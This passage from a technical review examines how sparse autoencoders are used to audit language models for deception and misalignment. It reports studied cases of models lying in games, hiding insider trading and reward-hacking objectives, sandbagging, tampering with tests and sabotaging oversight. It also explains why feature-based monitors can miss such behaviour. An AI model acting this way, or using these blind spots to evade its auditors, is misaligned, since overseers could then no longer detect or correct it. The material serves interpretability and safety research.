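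- **Keeping the error.** Researchers can add $h - \hat h$ back after changing a latent, so that the reconstruction does not itself alter the model's behaviour. This makes experiments cleaner, but the error remains unlabelled.

A lower reconstruction error also does not prove that the latents are better. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that comparing errors across sizes is unfair, since an autoencoder with more latents can reach a low error more easily.

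### Splitting and absorption

As an autoencoder grows, a general latent may split into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". An auditor can watch both, but this gets harder when a concept has dozens of fragments, and a larger autoencoder may add more fragments than new concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which only a third of an autoencoder's latents represented anything new compared with an autoencoder half its size.

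Absorption is harder to notice. The general latent is still present and seems reliable, but it doesn't activate in cases where a narrower latent activates instead.

Suppose a model represents deception by the direction $f_1$ and falsified test results by $f_2$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Falsifying results is a form of deception, so the activation is $f_1 + f_2$ when a coding agent falsifies results and $f_1$ when it deceives in any other way. We would like one latent for each direction, with both active on falsified results. But the following pair reconstructs the activations just as well:

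| Latent | Pattern the encoder looks for | Direction the decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| "Falsified test results" | $\sqrt{2}\,f_2$ | $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |

1. On other deception, $h = f_1$. The "deception" latent has strength 1 and the narrower latent has strength 0. The decoder returns $f_1$.
2. On falsified results, $h = f_1 + f_2$. The "deception" latent has strength $(f_1 - f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 0$, and the narrower latent has strength $\sqrt{2}$. The decoder returns $f_1 + f_2$.

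The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the total activation strength for falsified results is now 1.41 instead of 2, so the L1 penalty favours this solution. The solution also helps a TopK autoencoder, which needs one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result for any concept that occurs only together with a more general one.

The "deception" latent would be inactive every time the agent falsified its results, but an auditor who looked it up would find nothing wrong with it, because it would be active only on deceptive text. The narrower latent would be active when the agent falsified results, but an auditor might overlook it if its label mentioned only test results.

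Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model for the first letter of various words, choosing spelling because the right answer is known for every token. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but it was inactive on the token "short", which the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the first latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

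A general concept's latent can weaken even when the narrow concept doesn't always imply the general one. In a toy model where the general concept accompanied the narrow one 95% of the time, the general latent had a strength of 0.67 when both concepts were present and 1.00 when the general concept appeared alone. A monitor with a high threshold could miss the weaker signal.

Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. They tested spelling, where the correct answers are known. Nobody has comparable answers for deception, so we don't know how often absorption affects the concepts that matter most to an auditor.

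Matryoshka training addresses absorption. In a standard autoencoder that Bussmann and colleagues trained on a small model of children's stories, a latent for female words was inactive on "Lily" because "Lily" had its own latent. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, if the "Lily" latent comes after the general one, the general latent has to be active on "Lily" or the reconstruction from the earliest latents will be worse.

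In a toy model with known concepts, this method recovered the general latents almost exactly, while a standard autoencoder of the same size absorbed them. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption and better results at isolating and removing chosen concepts, but slightly worse reconstruction. This is probably the best-supported remedy for any of the defects in this section. However, it discourages absorption only between one nested set and the next. If the "deception" and "falsified test results" latents belong to the same set, training can still merge them.

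### Concepts that are not single directions

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent one direction, but some concepts seem to need several. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Months are a natural example, since December leads back to January.

Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle. An autoencoder can reconstruct all of them with three latents whose directions are 120° apart, using at most two at a time. A second autoencoder could do equally well with all three directions rotated by 60°. Both describe the same circle, and neither has a latent for "month". But they would appear to have found different features, because each direction in one is 60° from the nearest directions in the other, a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

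An auditor who studied these latents one at a time might wrongly conclude that the model barely uses the concept, because ablating one latent would disrupt how the model handles some months but not others. Sharkey and colleagues argue more broadly that a list of separate latents leaves out how features lie relative to one another, and that this arrangement seems to carry meaning.

Researchers can partly get around this by studying groups of latents together. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, built artificial data in which some true features shared a few dimensions. Autoencoders consistently found the space these features occupied, but not the individual features. This could help an auditor who knows which latents belong together, but a standard autoencoder doesn't group them.

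### Different seeds, different latents

The circle shows how two equally good autoencoders can disagree, and in practice the disagreement is large. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

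Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its nearest counterpart in the second run was unrelated. An auditor may therefore find no latent for a worrying concept just because of the random seed used to train the autoencoder.

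Gerasimov and colleagues got more reassuring results. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models, sizes and matching rules differ.

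The unstable latents also seemed less important. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. The researchers removed random latents of each kind, taking four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

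Unstable latents still aren't safe to ignore, because a latent for rare sabotage would also have almost no effect on average predictions. Extra runs are an inefficient way to find such a latent. If it appears in 5% of runs, five runs have only a 23% chance of including it.

Two recent methods make autoencoders more consistent. In one, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting autoencoder was far more stable, reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and remained competitive on standard benchmarks. But the method requires training several autoencoders first, and by design it discards latents that few runs find, which an auditor looking for rare concepts may want to keep.

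Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead change how a single autoencoder trains. Ordinary training lets a latent's encoder pattern $w_i$ drift away from its decoder direction $v_i$. Aligned training requires

$$w_i \cdot v_i = 1$$

for every latent. In ordinary ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents, about 20% of the latents were never active. Aligned training reduced this to nearly zero and also improved reconstruction. Autoencoders from different seeds became more alike too.

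More consistent latents did not always separate concepts better. Brzozowski and Chung tested whether switching off latents could remove an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, from a classifier of people's professions. Aligned training did better throughout on Pythia 160M, but on Gemma 2 2B ordinary training was slightly ahead when about 110 or fewer latents were active per token. Many public autoencoders fall in that range. They tested only these two fairly small models.

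Aligned training doesn't rule out absorption either. In the deception example, $(f_1 - f_2)\cdot f_1 = 1$ and $\sqrt{2}\,f_2 \cdot (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2} = 1$, so both latents already meet the requirement.

Claims of stability also need checking for shared initialisation. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of another method, archetypal autoencoders, to its use of the same initialisation in each run. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one random seed for every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection, so agreement between those autoencoders is weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

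### Good scores on a model that has learned nothing

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well the labels given to its latents predict when those latents are active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on the language model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen latents, then used the labels to judge which tokens in new passages had activated each latent.

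In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Several measures of reconstruction were also close. A gap remained in the smaller models.

The explanation may simply be that a random network, though it computes nothing useful, still gives each token a consistent starting vector, and traces of that vector survive in later layers. An autoencoder can then find a latent for, say, the token "la", and the label "the token la" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues also tested a version that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This left no consistent token identity to detect, and the label scores fell to roughly chance.

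The result shows that a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found what the model learned. An auditor could have a latent with the apparently accurate label "deception" that responds only to words such as "lie" and "deceive", and so would be inactive when the model deceived someone without using those words.

The comparison with random models doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The comparison also uses averages over many latents, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular latent is meaningful. The random models made very poor predictions with or without the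 autoencoder, so replacing activations with reconstructions is a meaningful test only for a trained model.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a model with random weights as a control and measuring how abstract the latents are. These checks would help an auditor reject an uninformative score, but they wouldn't improve the autoencoder. Their measure of abstractness, the variety of tokens that activate a latent, is only a rough guide. A latent could respond to many tokens because it represents a broad concept or because it responds to several unrelated things.

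### Using a base model's autoencoder on a fine-tuned model

Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it to follow instructions or hold conversations. It is tempting to reuse the base model's autoencoder, which saves compute and keeps the same latents and labels. But fine-tuning can change the activations. If it adds a new component $c\,u$, where $u$ is a direction and $c$ its strength, then the match for latent $i$ changes by

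$$c\,(w_i \cdot u).$$

If fine-tuning adds a component to the model's activations along a direction $u$ that is orthogonal to all the encoder patterns, no latent changes and the whole component ends up in the reconstruction error. An auditor who searched the latents for a flaw introduced this way would find no sign of it.

If $u$ overlaps with existing patterns, the readings may be misleading instead. In the earlier example of a recipe with a little French in it, the French latent had a match of 0.3 and a bias of −0.5, so it was inactive. Suppose fine-tuning gives the model a habit of flattering its user, and this adds 0.5 to the match. The match rises to 0.8, and the latent becomes active with a strength of 0.3 while still being labelled "French". A negative overlap could switch off a latent whose concept was still present.

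Fine-tuning also changes the layers that read the activation, so a latent that responds to the same text as before may have a different effect on the output.

The latents an autoencoder learns depend on its training text as well as on the model's weights. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on the kind of text used for base models generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. The omission is serious because refusal is central to how a chat model behaves. The study compared training texts and does not isolate the effect of changes to the model's weights.

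One check that takes little compute is to run both models on the same conversations and compare the reconstruction errors. A large rise would indicate that the old autoencoder no longer fits. A similar average would be only mildly reassuring, because a flaw that appears on very few tokens would hardly change it.

A more thorough remedy is to train a new autoencoder on the fine-tuned model, using conversations as the training data. But because of seed instability, the new latents may not match the old ones even where the model has not changed. A crosscoder trained on both models avoids this mismatch.

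## What a feature's label says about what the model is doing

Even if an autoencoder has a latent for deception that avoids the defects described above, an auditor who sees it activate still has to work out why, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

### Safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which reported latents in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, sycophantic praise, manipulation, the desire to seize power, "treacherous turns", and biding one's time while hiding one's strength.

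The autoencoders had too many latents to read through, so the researchers wrote prompts about a concept and checked which latents were most active. Many of these responded to punctuation or particular words, so the researchers often kept only latents that were active on every prompt in a set and inactive on contrasting prompts. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, for example by asking it for cases of AIs pretending to be good. They also ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a given output. Automatic labels made the results quicker to scan.

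Searching with prompts about a concept finds latents that respond to text about that concept. The passages that most strongly activated the "treacherous turns" latent included complaints about companies that add advertising once they dominate a market. Those for the "biding time" latent included lines about waiting years for revenge. The autoencoders' training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with users.

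Clamping a latent, which means holding it at a fixed strength on every token, also changed what Claude wrote. With the secrecy latent clamped at five times its highest value in the training text, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. With the sycophantic praise latent clamped at five times its own highest value, Claude lavished praise on someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

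Steering could make Claude more truthful. When a user asked it to forget a word, Claude claimed to have done so, although the word was still in the conversation. The researchers found that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Steering with a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. An auditor who searched only for labels containing "deception" would have missed both latents.

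Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Latents usually had to be set to strengths outside their observed range to produce interesting effects, so the experiments show what Claude can be made to do rather than what it normally does. Latents for dangerous AI became active when users asked Claude about itself, but this doesn't imply malicious goals, since Claude might use such a latent to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

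They also found one property of a label much easier to measure than another. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity is how often the latent is active when the concept is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept}).$$

Researchers found that when any of four simple latents, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, was strongly active, the input almost always matched its label. They had more trouble rigorously measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present. An auditor needs both an accurate label and high sensitivity, and needs them for "the model is deceiving someone", a much narrower concept than "deception".

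### One sentence in five situations

Consider the sentence "All the tests passed." A latent labelled "deception" might be active in any of these situations:

| What the model does | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reads about deception | A user pastes in a story in which an engineer lies to her manager with this sentence, and asks for a title. |
| Describes it | A user asks for such a story, and the model writes the engineer's line. |
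| Suspects it in someone else | A contractor's report contains the sentence, but the attached log shows failures. The model points this out. |
| Refuses it | A user asks the model to put the sentence in a report on tests that failed, and the model declines. |
| Practises it | The model runs the tests, sees them fail and tells the user that they passed. |

The label would be accurate in every case, but only the last is evidence that the model is misbehaving. In two of the others, the latent may be helping the model behave well.

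To rule out that a latent is active only because the model is reading about the labelled concept, an auditor can check whether the latent is active on the user's text or on the model's reply. This test is only partial, because attention carries information from the user's text into the reply.

Fiction needs a different comparison, because the model writes the sentence itself but doesn't assert it. The auditor can keep the failed tests and the sentence the same and change only whether the user asked for a story or a status report. To test for suspicion, the auditor can keep the report and the log the same and change who wrote the report. If the latent is equally active whether the author is the contractor or the model, it probably represents the mismatch between the report and the log.

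Refusing to lie is the hardest case to separate from lying, because the model has to represent the proposed lie to decline it. One option is to sample many replies to the same request and compare those that comply with those that refuse. Another is to suppress the latent. If the latent promotes lying, the model should then lie less often, but if the model uses it to recognise requests that it should refuse, the model could lie more.

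All of these comparisons also need an honest control, in which the tests passed and the model reports this in the same words.

The definition of a knowing falsehood in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons easier to design. It covers statements that a model asserts in its final reply while believing them to be false, and excludes misleading statements that are true. Evidence of belief can come from the conversation, such as a log of failed tests. It can also come from asking again without the pressure to lie, or from knowing that the model's training required it to learn the fact.

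Much of their training data also helps to distinguish lying from talking about lying. Each of these examples is a conversation in which the model has answered honestly or deceptively, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The reply is a lie if it is "Yes" after a deceptive answer or "No" after an honest one, so a latent that represents the current lie should be active in those two cases. A latent for deception as a topic could also be active when the model truthfully admits to an earlier lie.

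### Testing deception labels against lies

A direct test of sensitivity is to get a model to lie and see whether its deception latents become active. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, did this using a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden factions. They gave each model a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and part of the sixth. The model was the Fascist Leader and would win if the other players elected it president. Two players then asked which faction it belonged to. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them.

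All 38 models tested lied at least once. The researchers then used the Gemma Scope autoencoders to examine a Gemma 2 model and selected latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". These latents were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The results were similar for some examples from earlier research in which a simulated stockbroker hid its insider trading from its manager.

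They also steered Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's interface, using a version of the game about snails and slugs to avoid political associations. They selected more than 100 latents by hand, including many with labels related to deception. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, even with a deception latent at its minimum or maximum setting. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they applied it to a latent about bananas.

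The exceptions also matched their labels poorly. Suppressing three latents together occasionally stopped the lying, but the text became barely coherent. Raising a latent for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. Only one latent could make the model lie when it otherwise would not, and its label, "people falling for deception or trickery", describes the victims of deception.

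This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how often deception labels fail. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 games per model and reported no activation rates for the Gemma latents. They also prompted the models to play "ruthlessly to win". A latent for betrayal may not represent bluffing in a game, which the model may treat as ordinary play. Absorption could also explain the result, if narrower latents were active in place of the general ones.

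*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports a result similar to the secrecy result. Lim and colleagues told Qwen3-4B a random string, said that it had to stay hidden and then asked for it. Suppressing ten transcoder latents made every concealing answer disclose the string, and the two most central latents had labels about secrets and obscuring information. But amplifying the ten latents made only 21% of the disclosing answers conceal the string, and it made half of the concealing answers disclose it. Some success was also to be expected, because the latents were chosen partly because steering with them had flipped answers. A model that keeps a password secret on instruction need not be deceiving anyone, although the paper calls this behaviour deception. The same latents might be active in a bank's assistant that properly protects its customers'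 data.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) report evidence in favour of deception labels. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's interface, using latents for deception and roleplay. One of these, labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", was among the latents that had failed to stop the lies about snails. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression gave better scores in 28 of the 29 categories compared.

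These latents therefore affect whether answers are true. But a false answer to a trivia question is often a mistake rather than a lie, and amplification may have made the model worse at recalling facts. Berg and colleagues also found that, when prompted to focus on its own focus, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials with the latents suppressed and 16% with them amplified. This is hard to reconcile with a simple label. They suggest that the latents track honesty, in which case the model's usual denials of consciousness may be the roleplay. Since we don't know whether the model is conscious, the result can't confirm the label. The latents might instead affect how readily the model adopts a certain manner of speaking.

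Labels based on the text that activates a latent may differ from labels based on its effects, as they do for one latent labelled "provocative".

A model's activations can contain good evidence of a lie even when its labelled latents don't reveal it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two model organisms that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them had it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe flagged 94% of the lies and only 3% of the honest denials. The probe was a small transformer that read several layers at once and was trained on a large set of labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that a single latent would carry the same information.

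Probes can also be misinterpreted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Deception probes gave high scores to one such model, Cedar, across many evaluations. In tic-tac-toe, however, they tended to score it higher when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. The probes seemed to identify the right model without consistently identifying its deceptive moves.

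### Comparing concealment with confession

Researchers can also ignore the labels and look for latents that differ between deceptive and honest behaviour. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this with 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model to trade on inside information. Plots of the latents' activity separated replies in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". The latents may have separated the replies only because one group contained trades.

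A small independent study made a closer comparison, using a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it did so. The dataset contained 3,573 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other confessed it. The study averaged the model's activations at layer 50 over each reply, passed the averages through a public autoencoder with 65,536 latents and tested each latent for a difference between the two kinds of reply. It reports that 43 latents were significantly more active for concealment after correcting for the number of tests.

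The effect disappeared when the study averaged over the whole conversation instead of the reply alone. Dilution probably explains much of this. If the reply takes up $r$ of the $n$ tokens in a conversation, and the two conversations are otherwise identical and equally long, then

$$\bar h_{\text{conceal}} - \bar h_{\text{confess}} = \frac{r}{n}\left(\bar h^{\,\text{reply}}_{\text{conceal}} - \bar h^{\,\text{reply}}_{\text{confess}}\right).$$

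If a difference in activations appears only in a 100-token reply, averaging over the full 1,000-token conversation shrinks it to a tenth of its size, which may be too small to bring a latent above its threshold. An auditor who averages over long transcripts could therefore miss a clear signal in the few sentences where the model hides something.

It is less clear what the 43 latents represent. One was active on replies that opened with praise such as "That's an excellent question" and then changed the subject. Another responded to stock phrases like "As an AI language model". The study ran the same replies through the original Llama, which had no training in concealment. The latent for praise still showed about half the difference, so it partly reflects the style of the text. Latent 33404 is a better candidate for something the training introduced, because its difference almost vanished in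 the original model. The study doesn't report what that latent responds to.

The number 43 is also uncertain. The study's threshold for significance was about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$, but one of the five latents listed as passing has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The model only processed replies that were already in the dataset, so the latents might represent features of evasive text. A test on lies the model produced itself would be more convincing. The study included no steering or ablation, so we don't know whether any of the 43 latents helps to cause concealment.

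### Why a goal may have no latent of its own

Even a latent that was active exactly when a model lied would not reveal the lie's purpose. A goal is a pattern in how a model uses its concepts across many situations, and a model could have that pattern without a latent that represents it.

Imagine two shopping assistants, one of which secretly favours a brand called Acme. Each scores a product by

$$\text{score} = q + w\,b,$$

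where $q$ is the product's quality, and $b$ is 1 for Acme products and 0 for all others. The honest assistant has $w = 0$ and the biased one has $w = 0.5$. Suppose an Acme kettle has a quality of 0.6 and a rival kettle 0.8. The honest assistant gives them 0.6 and 0.8 and recommends the rival. The biased assistant gives them 1.1 and 0.8 and recommends Acme.

At the layer that computes $q$ and $b$, both assistants could have the same latents for quality and for Acme, active to the same degree on the same inputs. They differ only in how later layers use those latents. An autoencoder at a later layer might find a latent for "recommend Acme", but its activity could look like an ordinary decision about a kettle. The bias would show only across many products, for example if ablating the Acme latent repeatedly changed the recommendation to a better rival.

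Real goals could be harder to find than this because a model can pursue the same goal by different means. If a user had ruled out Acme, the biased assistant might exaggerate the faults of Acme's rivals or suggest waiting for a sale. Each tactic would involve different concepts, and some of the features for those concepts would have innocent labels.

The same difficulty applies to deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates a preference for a false statement from sensitivity to whether misleading the listener would be useful. In the example of the failed tests, an auditor could tell the model that the user has already seen the log. A model that lies to mislead would then have less reason to lie, while a model with a habit of reporting success might still report it. In experiments with guessing games and stock trading, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking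 behaviour without the proposed mechanism. Other interventions showed that what the listener knows can affect the model's preference for deception.

Even that mechanism wouldn't show that the goal came from the model's training. In the game about hidden factions, the prompt supplied both the aim of winning and the reason to lie. To attribute a goal to training, an auditor would need to see it persist when the prompt gives no reason for it.

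### Latents for stable dispositions

Some latents seem to track stable dispositions. A language model has to predict text by many kinds of speaker, and representing the kind of speaker helps it predict what comes next on almost any subject. Training could therefore produce a single direction that affects behaviour in many situations. The strongest example is the persona latents that OpenAI found in its work on emergent misalignment.

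In a milder example from Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent was active in many conversations between a user and the assistant, and in ordinary text it responded to dialogue and to people described as assistants. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to minus two times its maximum, Claude dropped its usual persona and answered more like a human. The latent seems to affect Claude's general behaviour, though the evidence is a demonstration rather than a systematic test.

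It would be enough for an auditor to find a latent that is reliably active when the model pursues the goal and inactive otherwise, even if the latent doesn't constitute the goal. For the biased shopping assistant, that might be a latent for promoting a product, if it was unusually active whenever Acme was an option. The auditor would have to check this across unrelated products and against an honest assistant, because they couldn't tell from the latent's label alone.

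Sycophancy may be easier to detect this way than a hidden objective. A tendency to flatter can be much the same in every conversation and doesn't require a plan, so one latent could capture a large part of it. The same may be true of emergent misalignment. Goal misgeneralisation may leave no such sign. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was neither hostile nor deceitful, and a language model that had learned a similar mistaken goal could have an entirely normal persona.

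## Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for latents that changed during training instead of searching for suspicious labels. Researchers call this model diffing. The best-known example is OpenAI's discovery of persona latents in GPT-4o, one of the clearest successes for sparse autoencoders in misalignment research.

### The procedure

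Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, start with a model, a fine-tuned copy of it, and a set of prompts on which the copy behaves badly. Wang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts, pass their activations through the same autoencoder, and average each latent's strength over all the tokens.
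2. Rank the latents by how much their average strength rose:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar z_i^{\text{ before}}.$$

3. Steer with the highest-ranked latents and grade the answers. A latent that drives the bad behaviour should produce it when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the copy.
4. Work out what the successful latents represent, for example by reading the text that activates them most.

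Ranking takes little computing time, whereas steering requires the model to write a new set of answers for every latent. Ranking therefore cuts millions of latents down to a list short enough to test by steering.

The choice of the "before" model matters. Suppose that two latents have these average strengths:

| Latent | Original model | After good medical advice | After bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
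| Medical terms | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Villains | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The bad-advice model's largest increase over the original model is in medical terms (0.40, compared with 0.18 for villains). Relative to the good-advice model, medical terms are unchanged and villains are 0.15 higher. For this reason, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on good advice as its reference.

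### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Each dataset had about 6,000 examples. GPT-4o itself wrote the advice questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. For a question about nosebleeds after a sauna, the obviously wrong answer was to spend more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one was to take aspirin beforehand to thin the blood.

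The researchers then gave each model 44 open-ended prompts, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the share of answers rated 4 or 5. The researchers replaced refusals and incoherent, off-topic or absurd answers with new samples. GPT-4o scored 0% before fine-tuning. Models trained on wrong advice about maths, science, health or cars scored between 56% and 71%, and the model trained on insecure code scored 20%. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

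Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. It had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active on any token. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned chat models. They did this because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training, although this shortcut can hide features that first appear in fine-tuning.

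They averaged the rise in each latent over nine misaligned models and steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000 latents. For the 40 most effective, they found the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The ten best latents included these four:

| Rank by rise in activity | What the latent responds to | GPT-4o's misalignment score when steered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 57% |
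| 89 | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | 43% |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 38% |
| 55 | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 23% |

The other six gave scores between 6% and 15%. None of the nine latents that rose most is among the ten. A large rise is therefore a reason to test a latent, but it doesn't show that the latent matters.

Wang and colleagues call latent 10 the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it was most active on passages such as a transcript of German airmen laughing about their bombing raids. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and especially to those that ask the model to play a character without limits. It would be more active on such a prompt than on an ordinary instruction about 96% of the time. When steered with the latent, GPT-4o answered like a comic-book villain.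 For example, its answer when offered a single wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives. The label is more trustworthy than most because it is based on how the latent changes the model's answers as well as on what activates it.

Subtracting the latent's direction from the misaligned models made them behave better. OpenAI reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. The latent does not account for everything the training changed. Steering with it led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering with the latent for sarcasm and satire did increase errors.

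Wang and colleagues tested one explanation for why training on bad advice about cars would strengthen a villain persona. They steered the original GPT-4o with latent 10 and measured how well it predicted each training dataset. Its loss fell on every wrong-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct one. A model that becomes more like this character therefore predicts the bad advice better, and it also picks up the character's other habits. This shows that strengthening the persona would reduce the loss on bad advice, but not that training actually reduced it this way.

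A reinforcement learning experiment provides some independent support. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward is one number per answer, so it carries far less information than a written example, which suggests the model already had such a persona to draw on.

### Warning signs and false reassurance

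The rise in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main fine-tuning experiments. Its average over one prompt was usually enough to tell them apart, although prompts from the misalignment test worked better than ordinary instructions. The result is weaker evidence because nine of the misaligned models were used to select the latent. However, the latent also identified the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used to select it.

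Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, the models still scored 0% for misalignment, but latent 10 was already substantially more active. The researchers suggest that such latents could give early warning of misalignment.

Each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that the latent rises before bad behaviour appears within a single training run. How to classify a model trained on 5% bad data is also unclear. The latent's reading is a correct warning if the model would misbehave on prompts outside the test, but a false alarm if it would behave well everywhere.

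After fine-tuning on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by tampering with unit tests or hard-coding the results, GPT-4o still scored 0% for misalignment, but latent 10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. The warning was justified, because in other tests the model more often claimed results from tools it didn't have, sabotaged oversight and invented facts.

But latent 10 was a poor guide to what had gone wrong, since steering with it did not increase the false claims about tools. When the researchers repeated the comparison using prompts from these other tests, they found a latent for characters who lie to one another, which was the second most effective at producing such claims. A latent for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at making the model sabotage oversight.

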